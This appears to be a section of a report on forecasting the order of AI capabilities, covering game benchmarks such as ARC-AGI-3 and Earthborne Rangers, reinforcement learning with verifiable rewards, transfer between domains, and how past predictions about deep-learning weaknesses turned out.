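Results on other games suggest a broader improvement. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), models got better at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained on. On Slay the Spire, a card-based computer game, frontier models went within months from barely winning to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, according to a report summary on Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*. Slay the Spire is popular, so training text probably covers it well. The undisclosed game is better evidence, but Epoch AI doesn't say how much models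 improved on it.

Astra's way of playing also suggests that it learned the rules of each game. It invented a compact notation for the objects and their behaviour, and with the Provider Adapter it needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. This falls short of what Chollet's 2019 definition requires, because the benchmark counts a model's moves within each game but not its practice during training. A system that had trained on a million similar games would therefore appear to learn quickly. Efficiency also depends on which resource is measured. Astra's run at 62.7% cost about $475 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

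The most likely explanation is a combination of better models and better memory, plus an unknown contribution from practice on similar games. The size of that contribution matters a great deal for forecasting other areas, because gains that came mostly from general improvement should extend to other unfamiliar tasks, while gains that came mostly from practice should extend only to similar games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a related worry that this family of tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize itself does not call Astra a general intelligence, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

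### A poor guide to what would stay hard

The foundation built ARC-AGI-3 around abilities that models were known to lack. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed exploration, planning, memory and finding a goal among them. A forecaster in March 2026 who expected the weakest areas to stay weak would have ranked these games among the slowest to improve, but within six months they were one of the areas that had improved most.

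The foundation made a similar but more specific mistake when it expected that even a model that could win would need many more moves than people. Once frontier models understood a game, they usually played about as efficiently as people did. The foundation was right about harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that developers would build the best ideas from outside researchers into their own products, and the features that lifted Astra to 99.9% are of that kind.

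Models start with low scores on a test built around a known weakness, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and publicity and prize money then attract effort to it. A famous weakness may therefore disappear sooner than an obscure one. But ARC-AGI-1, which was also built around a known weakness, lasted five years, until models began to reason at length before answering. Nobody could have predicted from the low starting score how long it would last.

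The workaround test from the previous section would have done better here. In late July, OpenAI published its experiment with retained reasoning, in which a simple change to the model's memory tripled its score. Astra arrived five weeks later. This is only one success, chosen with hindsight, and the next case is less encouraging.

### Replaying a board game

While ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within one short game, Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a model gets better at a long game by playing it repeatedly. Epoch AI reported the first results on 1 July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). The game, Earthborne Rangers, is a card-based wilderness adventure obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced player two to four hours and offer 21 objectives.

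Models received the rulebook, a card database and a map, then played the segment 10 or 30 times. They could take notes and were told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 completed far fewer than the 20 objectives an expert player completes, and their scores hardly changed over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat their predecessors from the previous year, but only because their scores were higher from the start.

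Epoch attributed the poor scores to weak play within each game and too little experimentation. Enemies and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round and could play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round and played 7.7 rounds a day, not far above the 5.3 for random play. The models also kept returning to the same few decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score and they could use most playthroughs to explore.

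Giving the models an expert's strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Under the workaround test, such a small gain suggested that the weakness would last. But Epoch later found that a more specific guide had a larger effect, so part of the problem was the first guide.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card that bypasses much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch banned it because it wanted to measure learning in general, not the discovery of one trick. Frontier models still scored above the median human on average. The ban is reasonable for that purpose, but good learners also find overpowered strategies, so results with and without the card are both informative.

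A high score doesn't prove learning, since a stronger model may simply play better from the start. Epoch now measures the difference directly:

learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games with no practice

The two terms come from separate runs, and in the unpractised run the model knows that both games count. In July the learning scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two to three. The headline of the July report is therefore out of date, but a gain of two to five objectives out of 21 is modest for eight practice games.

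Outside auditors from Generality Labs thought the setup could hide some of the models' ability to learn. The models' notes filled up with anecdotes and contradictions, so the auditors proposed regularly prompting the models to reorganise them. Epoch declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the skill. The benchmark is therefore more useful for forecasting what models will do unaided than what they could do with help.

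### Is learning on the job the main bottleneck?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that developers' spending shows they don't expect models to learn unfamiliar tasks by themselves soon. Developers pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel, while people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel reasons that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills by themselves, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't.

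Patel illustrates the problem with the example of a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a network for that. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains a hundred such small tasks, so training a network for each would never be worthwhile. People are valuable because they learn these tasks from a few corrections.

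The argument from spending is the weaker of the two, because developers would pay for browser training even if their models learned well on the job. Training a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it again. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but his point about skills specific to one workplace still holds, because no developer can train for those in advance.

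A reader's comment on the essay offers two replies. With enough varied training, models might become good at entering a new situation, working out what to do and keeping notes in files, without any change to their parameters. Or thousands of copies could collect experience from their jobs and use it to train the next version. Even if the models needed a thousand times more data than a person, the copies together might learn a new job sooner. The commenter concedes that the second approach would fail for skills such as winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times in parallel.

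The evidence from 2026 partly supports the first reply. Models played much better within short games when their reasoning was preserved, and they began to benefit from their own notes in Earthborne Rangers. But both results come from tasks that last hours and have a definite score, whereas a new employee learns over months, often from vague feedback. The results also don't refute Patel, who had predicted gradual progress of this sort, with human-level learning on the job another five to ten years away.

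Forecasters may now need more than one score per area. Two areas with the same first-attempt score could have very different scores after ten attempts, and the models' gains from practice in Earthborne Rangers are now large enough to measure. Epoch also warns that tests before release can't put a limit on a model's abilities if it keeps improving through use.

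## How checkable answers and transfer shape progress

Models still acquire most of their skills during training, so forecasters need to know which skills developers can train cheaply. The main new method of recent years is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Karpathy writes in a review of 2025, reproduced by MarketNews, that RLVR delivered so much capability per dollar that it used computing power originally meant for pretraining.

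In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where, beyond mathematics and code, developers can grade hard problems automatically, and how far gains in the graded areas spill over into others. If little spills over, the areas with checkable answers should improve fastest, but if a lot does, checkability is a much weaker guide to which areas will.

### What happens in a training step

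Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe a typical set-up in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained two open language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions, with enough randomness that the answers differed. An automatic checker gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

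The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compares each reward with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it has to produce one itself.

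If all 16 answers are wrong or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For a model that succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is 1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

| Success rate on the question | Chance that 16 answers include both right and wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
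| 20% | 97% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 56% |
| 99% | 15% |

RLVR works best on questions that the model sometimes gets right. Cheng and colleagues removed questions that a weaker model solved at least 15 times out of 16. They also removed questions that a stronger model never solved, some of which probably had wrong answer keys.

A checker alone is not enough for a model to improve. In the laundry task from the first section, a program can easily tell whether a simulated robot has put a shirt into the machine, but a model that never manages it has no successes to reinforce. Developers can often solve this by starting with an easier version of the task. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to spell words backwards, beginning with three-letter words and lengthening them whenever its performance passed 70%. It learned faster and finished with better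 results than a model that practised on all lengths from the start. Developers can also begin with imitation. Toner notes that DeepSeek first trained its reasoning model R1 to imitate thousands of long chains of thought. For a forecaster, a score of zero matters less if an easier version of the task exists.

Checking also has to be fast and cheap. A run of 200 steps with 8,192 answers per step produces about 1.6 million answers. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 70 years of full-time work. Toner adds that harder tasks require more specialised graders, so developers can't just hire large numbers of low-paid workers.

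A checker can also help after training, because a model can make many attempts at a problem and a reliable checker makes it easy to choose among them. Toner gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which reached 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles by making 1,024 attempts at each one and choosing among them by an undisclosed method.

### The verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned these conditions into a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do, since anyone can invent a diet in a minute but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every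 task that is both solvable and easy to check.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. The first five rows of the table apply them to two invented examples, a programming task and a management decision. The last row adds a requirement from Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), that the model can start fresh on each attempt.

| Property | Repairing a program | Deciding whether to open a second factory |
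|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Yes, if the tests cover what users need | Partly, since managers may weigh profit, jobs and risk differently |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually | No, it takes years |
| Many solutions can run through the check at once | Yes, on separate machines | No, the company decides only once |
| The check closely tracks quality | Depends on the tests | Poorly, since competitors and luck also affect profits |
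| Solutions can be ranked | Yes, by tests passed or speed | Not against options that nobody tried |
| A fresh start is possible | Yes, by restoring the files | No |

A developer could build a simulated company in which a model opens thousands of factories. That would fix most of the problems in the last column, but the model would be learning to run the simulated company, and its decisions would be only as good as the simulation's assumptions about customers and competitors.

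A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Toner's example is whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance, which takes a laboratory experiment to find out. A poem that must meet several formal constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is easy. Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for competition mathematics and a thorough set of tests for code.

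The fourth property, low noise, matters most where models are weak. Suppose a checker misjudges 5% of answers at random. If the model is right half the time, 95% of the rewarded answers are correct. If it is right only 1% of the time, about 16% of them are correct. Random errors mainly slow training, because correct answers still receive more reward on average. Systematic errors are worse, because the model learns to give wrong answers that the checker accepts.

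Noisy answer checks also reduce the amount of usable training material. In science, Cheng and colleagues had a small language model compare each answer with a reference answer. Because this check was less reliable, they filtered the questions more strictly and kept only 3,600 of 31,700, compared with 54,400 of 118,200 in mathematics.

Karpathy makes a similar forecast based on verifiability. In his longer post, which MarketNews reproduces, he expects rapid progress on checkable tasks and slower progress on creative work, strategic work, and tasks that need real-world context and common sense. Skills that nobody can verify have to come from generalisation or imitation, which he considers weaker. An O'Reilly article welcomes the focus on verifiability but warns that verification might be harder than training the models.

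Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But he also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so there are few for comparison, and models might have improved on those too. The law also doesn't include dates. A program can check a clock reading instantly, but the best models still failed to read clocks correctly most of the time in September 2025. Wei expects AI to solve the solvable problems that have all five properties "in the next few years", which is too vague to rank them.

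### How transfer can change the order

Transfer is improvement in one area caused by training in another. A simple formula shows how it can upset a ranking based on checkability:

gain in an area = effort spent there + sum of (transfer rate × effort spent elsewhere)

Suppose developers spend 8 units of effort on mathematics, 2 on questions about tables, and none on business advice. Without transfer, the gains are 8, 2 and 0. If training in mathematics transfers to business advice at a rate of 0.4 and to tables at 0.05, the gains become 8, 2.4 and 3.2. Business advice then improves faster than tables, even though nobody trained on it and a program can't check it.

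Researchers can estimate such rates by training a model in one area and testing it in the others. Cheng and colleagues did this for mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and "simulation", which means working out what a program will do without running it. They took 3,000 questions from each area, trained a separate copy of the model on each set and another on all 18,000, then tested the copies on 13 tasks.

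Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training questions came from other areas. To improve at logic, simulation and tables, they mostly needed training questions from the same area. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. Training on other areas readily raised scores on the easier mathematics and code tests, but raised them much less on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench.

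In each area, the copy trained on the mixture did about as well as the copies specialised in that area, or better. It trained on as many questions from each area as the specialised copies did, so the extra variety caused little interference. A developer can therefore add a new area without losing much performance in the old ones, at least with six areas.

Training on harder questions can make gains spread less to other kinds of tasks. The researchers compared a 7-billion-parameter model that trained on all their mathematics questions with one that trained mainly on the harder ones. The second scored higher on the 2024 AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks (73.1% against 82.3%), though it gained 3.5 points on a harder test about tables. As developers move to harder problems in a mature area, forecasters shouldn't assume that gains will keep spreading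 to other areas at the earlier rate.

### Games that help with algebra

Stojanovski and colleagues found more transfer when they trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category of puzzle and tested them on others. Their library can generate endless new puzzles in more than 100 task types, so a model is less likely to have memorised the answers. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

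| Test area | Before training | After algorithm puzzles | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% | – | 45.6% |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% | – | 6.8% |
| Pattern and cognition puzzles | 11.6% | – | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Graphs (networks of linked points) | 19.8% | – | 28.9% | 22.5% |
| ARC-style grid puzzles | 6.5% | – | – | 4.3% |

Across all the experiments, performance improved in 13 of the 16 reported combinations and got worse in 3. It got worse both times on the grid puzzles, which agrees with Cheng and colleagues, who found almost no transfer to ARC puzzles.

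Game training raised the algebra score by 22 points, but in a separate experiment it raised the score on an unseen game only from 0% to 3.3%. The model probably learned habits from the games, such as working through a problem step by step and giving a final answer in the expected form, rather than algebra itself. The form of the answer can affect the score because a program may mark a correct answer as wrong if it can't find it. The researchers scored only correctness in these tests and did not separate the effects of the two habits.

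### Changing the questions and the rewards separately

Mathematics, code and games all have checkable answers, so these experiments provide little evidence about transfer to areas without them. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested such transfer directly. Some models learned from an automatic check and others from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores a whole response without seeing a correct answer. The study paired each kind of reward with different kinds of question, using 5,000 questions each time and the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

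The mixed-field questions came from the web and mostly covered science and engineering. AlpacaEval, in the last column, measures how often a judge, here another language model, prefers the tested model's response to an open-ended request over a rival's.

| Training questions and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
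| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Mixed fields, automatic check | 77.6% | 12.1% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Mixed fields, reward model | 78.6% | 11.4% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Scores on mathematics and code improved by similar amounts regardless of the questions and reward used in training. Training on conversation raised MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, although the reward model had no answer key. With the same questions, training with the automatic check led to scores a few points higher on code than training with the reward model, and slightly higher on the AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests.

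The quality of open-ended responses depended much more on how the model was trained. Training on mathematics with an automatic check raised the AlpacaEval score by 45% as much as training on conversation with a reward model did, or 63% as much in log-odds. Training on a larger number of checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, another model of the same size, trained on 230,000 of them from many fields and scored only 30.3%.

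This is the best evidence here that areas without checkable answers lag, a claim Ord and Anthropic dispute. But spillover was far from zero, and some of the rise from 4.3% probably came from a raw pretrained model learning to respond helpfully at all.

A weakness of the test of open-ended quality is that the reward model and the judge are both neural networks and may share biases. When Yin and colleagues switched to a different judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the score for conversation training fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the score for training on automatically checked mathematics fell from 29.9% to 8.9%. Conversation training still scored higher, and most of the gap in log-odds remained (1.3 with the first judge and 1.1 with the second), so the comparison depends less on the choice of judge than the scores do.

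### Does reinforcement learning only draw out what is already there?

One explanation for these results is that pretraining supplies the knowledge and reinforcement learning makes the model use it more reliably. Cheng and colleagues review earlier findings that support this. Models improved at mathematics after training on a single example, and even after training with random or wrong rewards. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so the ability must already have been in the model. The effect was often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families.

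Researchers test the idea with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. Its average success rate has risen from 10% to 50%, but training has narrowed the range of problems it can solve. With 64 attempts at each, the original model would almost certainly have solved both, while the trained one still solves only the first.

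On AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six areas showed this pattern. It did better than the original model with few attempts, but the original caught up at 64. The 32-billion-parameter version stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, training expanded what both sizes could solve. Yin and colleagues also found improvement at every number of attempts they tried, but they stopped at 32, before the point where the original model caught up in the other study. The measure also depends partly on settings, since making the trained models' answers more random raised their scores with many attempts.

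Other results fit the explanation better. Training on 1,000 conversation prompts raised the HumanEval score from 58.5% to 83.5%, and 5,000 prompts added nothing further, though 1,000 conversations are too few to teach programming. Stojanovski and colleagues gave two models similar practice in mathematics, and the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark while Meta's Llama gained 1.1. Something in the Qwen model's earlier training had apparently left it with more ability for the practice to draw out.

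Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that logic, simulation and tables needed their own training because pretraining covers them less. They inferred this coverage, since Qwen's training data isn't public and outsiders can't count examples in it as other researchers did for models with public data. Task difficulty could also explain some of the pattern, because the ARC puzzles and one of the simulation tests had among the lowest starting scores. But difficulty is a poor explanation for tables, since 7-billion-parameter models without table training scored above 50% on one of the table tests.

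Reinforcement learning plausibly draws out existing skills with little compute where pretraining covered them well, and builds new skills more slowly where it did not. Hard mathematics is well covered in pretraining and its answers are easy to check, which would help explain why scores kept rising at a fixed level of pretraining compute. Gains from drawing out existing skills should also run out sooner than gains from building new ones. A sharp rise after the introduction of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may be a one-off gain of the first kind, in which case extrapolating from it would overestimate later progress.

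All these experiments used small open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the transfer tests used at most 18,000 training questions. Yin and colleagues limited each response to about 3,000 tokens and did not test long tasks with tools. Frontier developers train far larger models for much longer. Transfer could be greater in those models because they have more knowledge to draw out, or smaller because long training on hard problems uses up the easy general gains. The direction of the results is therefore more useful for forecasting than the transfer rates.

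### Grading without an answer key

Developers can train models on more kinds of tasks by having language models do the grading. According to Toner, the main attraction is that a model can evaluate almost anything, and the main risk is that its evaluation may not track what people care about. A grader doesn't need to be able to do the task it grades, just as a person who can't design a logo can still tell a professional one from an amateur one.

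Model graders need different amounts of help. The science checker that Cheng and colleagues used had only to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer. A reward model has no reference and relies on patterns in human preferences. Written rubrics fall between the two. An expert lists what a good response should contain, and a grading model marks each item:

reward = sum of the weights of the items met / sum of all weights

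For the factory decision, a rubric might give 3 points for estimating demand, 2 for comparing locations and 1 for considering a delay. A proposal that does the first two earns 5/6. Partial credit helps most when good responses are rare. But the rubric rewards a well-argued proposal, which can still lead to a factory that loses money. Training with rubrics should therefore improve the written parts of management sooner than it improves the decisions.

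Experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that a grader can be quite small. Reward models with 3 and 4 billion parameters produced about the same results as one with 8 billion on Arena-Hard, a second test of open-ended responses, but lower scores on AlpacaEval (about 54% against 61.2%). They also combined methods successfully, training a model first on mathematics with an automatic check and then on conversation with a reward model. It scored 83.2% on MATH-500, the best of all their 4-billion-parameter runs, and 48.8% on AlpacaEval.

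These results cover requests that a judge can assess by reading one response. They don't establish that model graders work for a legal strategy or a research plan, where a persuasive response may be wrong. Toner treats this as a question to answer separately for each kind of problem. A forecaster can test it with little effort by asking experts to rank a sample of responses and comparing their ranking with the grader's. If the rankings agree even on the best responses, the area is in effect checkable. If they agree only on the bad ones, training will probably stall once the model stops making obvious mistakes.

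### Where developers spend their effort

A cheap checker is useless until someone builds training tasks around it. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, treats the attention an area gets in training as a second cause of jaggedness, alongside verifiability. (A language model wrote the summary from a transcript of his talk.)

The effects of checkability and investment are hard to separate. Toner points out that coding is easy to check, but also lucrative and familiar to AI companies' own staff. Developers would have had reasons to invest in it even if it had been harder to check. Progress on WeirdML's easily checked but neglected programming problems did not speed up with reasoning models. This suggests that checkability isn't enough without investment, though WeirdML is only one benchmark.

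Spending on training tasks could be a leading indicator of progress, because developers have to create or buy the tasks before scores rise. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that rising benchmark scores reflect billions of dollars of spending as well as larger models and better research ideas. A new supplier of accounting tasks, for instance, would be a reason to expect faster progress in accounting, but weaker evidence for progress in management unless the training transfers.

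Outsiders see little of this spending and can't always tell what it achieved. OpenAI said that it trained Deep Research, its web research tool, with reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Toner could not tell whether the company had found a way to check such tasks at large scale, or whether earlier training in mathematics and code meant that the model needed only a little browsing practice. If the first explanation is right, each new area would need its own large investment. If the second is right, models could soon improve at other kinds of research and office work with little practice in each.

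## How past forecasts of the order of capabilities turned out

People were predicting which tasks AI would master next long before developers could buy training tasks for language models. Some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

A forecast can get the dates wrong, the order wrong, or both. In this invented example, two people predict when AI will master four skills:

| Skill | Actual year | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
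|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2023 | 2033 | 2026 |
| Second | 2024 | 2034 | 2025 |
| Third | 2025 | 2035 | 2024 |
| Fourth | 2026 | 2036 | 2023 |

Suppose forecaster A's dates are ten years too late for every skill but in the right order, while forecaster B's dates are off by only two years on average but in reverse order. Rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones, with 0 meaning no relationship, so A scores 1 and B scores −1. A government deciding which skill to prepare for first would do better to follow A.

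### Rules of thumb

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than to make them see and move like small children. Treated as a forecast, it implies that computers would learn to do mathematics before they learned to do laundry. That was right, since models reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad while none of the nine language models in the humanoid test could load a washing machine.

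However, the paradox would have been a poor guide in the 2010s, and it has held up better for movement than for perception. In *Deep Learning* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus reviewed the first five years of the boom in deep learning, which means training networks with many layers. He found that the networks' great successes were in recognising speech and images, and that they struggled with reasoning. Different perceptual abilities also improved at different times. Networks could recognise objects in photographs by 2012, but the best model still misread most analog clocks in September 2025.

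Marcus quoted the deep learning researcher Andrew Ng as saying that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. Marcus objected that people can understand a sentence or a scene in a second, but machines couldn't do either reliably. His objection still holds for scenes, since the best model remains far behind people at inferring things from a picture at a glance.

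Ng's rule doesn't cover longer tasks, so success at olympiad problems doesn't contradict it. But if thinking time predicts the order of capabilities well, models should do best on the tasks that people finish fastest. The table compares five tests from earlier sections.

| Test | Time a person needs | Best score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from pictures | A glance | 53.6% |
| Analog clocks | Seconds | 66.7% |
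| Desktop tasks (OSWorld-Verified) | About 2 minutes | 90.2% |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | About 5 minutes | 95.0% |
| Desktop workflows (OSWorld 2.0) | About 1.6 hours | 44.3% |

The rank correlation between human time and score across the five tests is −0.05, treating the two shortest times as tied. If human time were a perfect guide, it would be −1. Five tests are too few for a precise estimate, and designers chose some of these tasks because models found them hard. Still, there is no sign that human time predicts the order of scores across different areas.

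Ng's rule works better within a single area. Models do much better on two-minute desktop tasks than on desktop workflows that take an hour and a half, and METR's time horizons rely on the same pattern in software. Ng's threshold was about right for software for a while, since METR estimates that GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. But that horizon has doubled about every seven months, so a rule with a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly.

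Machine-learning practitioners also had rules of thumb based on earlier successes. By 2020, they could assume that a large network would solve almost any problem that a simpler learning algorithm had solved, or that was very similar to one that networks had already solved. A network could probably also learn a task that people can do with little data and little background knowledge.

Clock reading fits these rules well, because the picture is small, the task needs little context, and networks already recognised many other things in images. Yet models were still bad at it in September 2025. The rules are about networks trained for the task, and the general models tested on the clock benchmark may have had little practice at it. Scores then rose quickly, as one might expect for a feasible task that developers had neglected. So the rules can help identify weaknesses that are easy to fix, but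 they can't be used to predict when anyone will fix them. They also give little reason to expect models to do hours of software work on a large code base, because that work requires a lot of data and context.

### A task list from 2016

A list of tasks written before the results were known tests a forecasting rule more fairly than examples chosen afterwards, which can easily make the rule look good or bad. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) contains 32 tasks from a survey of machine-learning researchers, ranging from telephone banking to writing a bestselling novel.

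In the same survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined estimate was a 50% chance within 45 years. Individual answers ranged from high confidence that it would happen within ten years to a 10% chance by the end of the century, so the combined estimate is a weak guide to dates.

The individual tasks are more useful for checking the order, because many of them now have something close to a test result.

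| Task on the 2016 list | Closest later result | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | 97% on repairs of real software bugs | Done |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably done, but the contests differ |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play | Fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3 | Done for small puzzle games |
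| Learn to sort lists much longer than those in training | Small transformers often fail on longer inputs | Depends on whether the system may write a program |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | No language model could load a washing machine | Not done by language models |

Neural networks learned programming and contest mathematics before laundry, as Moravec's paradox predicts. Wei's verifier's law only partly fits this case, because it is easy to check whether a shirt is folded. Laundry may have lagged because physical practice is slow. A specialised robot might also do better at folding than the general language models did at loading.

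The sorting task shows how wording can decide whether a forecast was right. A current language model can write a few lines of code that sort a list of any length, although a small transformer trained on short lists may fail on long ones. A forecaster who pictured a network without tools would have given a different date from one who pictured a system with them.

At least eight of the tasks also limit how much the system may train. One requires a program to beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as they have. AlphaGo had already defeated the champion Lee Sedol when AI Impacts published the list, but it had probably played about 100 million games against itself, and Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. It had therefore used about 2,000 times as much practice as the task allows. This is Chollet's distinction between skill and the speed of acquiring it, and a survey that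 mixes the two can't give a single order of areas.

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) criticises surveys that ask experts for dates, because the questions are ambiguous and the experts have no training in forecasting. It adds that a date doesn't show why an expert chose it or what would change the expert's mind. Lists of weaknesses avoid this problem because they include reasons.

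### Were the weaknesses real?

Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning and gave examples of most of them. A network that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In another experiment, researchers added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus concluded that the networks had learned superficial patterns that worked only close to their training data.

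An experiment Marcus ran in 1997 shows how this can happen. He trained small networks to copy numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks received each number in binary, with one input node for each digit, so for 7 the nodes for 4, 2 and 1 were on. After training, they could copy some new even numbers but failed on all the odd ones, typically giving 14 for 15.

This happens because each training step changes a connection in proportion to the signal it carries. Even numbers never turn on the input node for 1, so the connections from that node carry no signal and never change. The output node for 1 should always be off during training, so training pushes it towards off. When given 15, the network therefore copies the 8, the 4 and the 2 and drops the 1. Marcus found that adding nodes or layers didn't help.

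The diagnosis was correct, and the same network with the same training would fail in the same way today. But a language model can easily copy odd numbers, because its training text contains many of them. Developers could remove this failure by extending the training data to cover the failing cases, without solving the general problem. A forecaster using this kind of weakness has to predict both how networks behave outside their training data and what that data will cover in a few years.

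Three years later, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) made a similar diagnosis. It describes deep learning as brittle and attributes this to shortcut learning, in which a network gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. It also lists the approaches that were exciting people in mid-2021, including deep reinforcement learning and transformers that learn by prediction, which together became the basis of today's reasoning models. For someone in 2021 forecasting the next five years, this list was at least as useful as the diagnosis.

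Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning* argued that even with hundreds of thousands of product descriptions and the matching source code, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the right code. It described reasoning, including programming, as out of reach, along with long-term planning. The argument was about training on pairs of descriptions and programs, which isn't how developers built today's coding models. But a reader who used it to rank areas by how soon they would improve would have put programming near the end, and programming became one of the fastest to improve.

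### Eight weaknesses, checked in 2026

To judge how well such lists work as forecasts, the table counts a weakness as overcome if, by November 2026, a model had reached at least 90% of the human score on a closely related test, or 90% of the available marks if there is no human score. In one of the tests, from *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models predicted whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date.

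| Weakness | Named by | Best result on a related test | Overcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule from a few examples | Marcus | 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 | Yes |
| Transferring skills to new situations | Marcus | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with preserved reasoning, 62.7% without | Yes, with preserved reasoning |
| Inferring what isn't stated | Marcus | 53.6% on inference from pictures (people: 93.1%) | No |
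| Coping with a changing world | Marcus | 53% on yes-or-no forecasts by Wu and colleagues (guessing: 50%) | No |
| Programming | Keras Blog | 97% on SWE-bench Verified | Yes |
| Long-term planning | Keras Blog | 44.3% on OSWorld 2.0 | No |
| Mathematical reasoning | Cremer and Whittlestone | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI | Yes |
| Flexible memory | Cremer and Whittlestone | Practice adds two to five of 21 objectives in Earthborne Rangers | Unclear |

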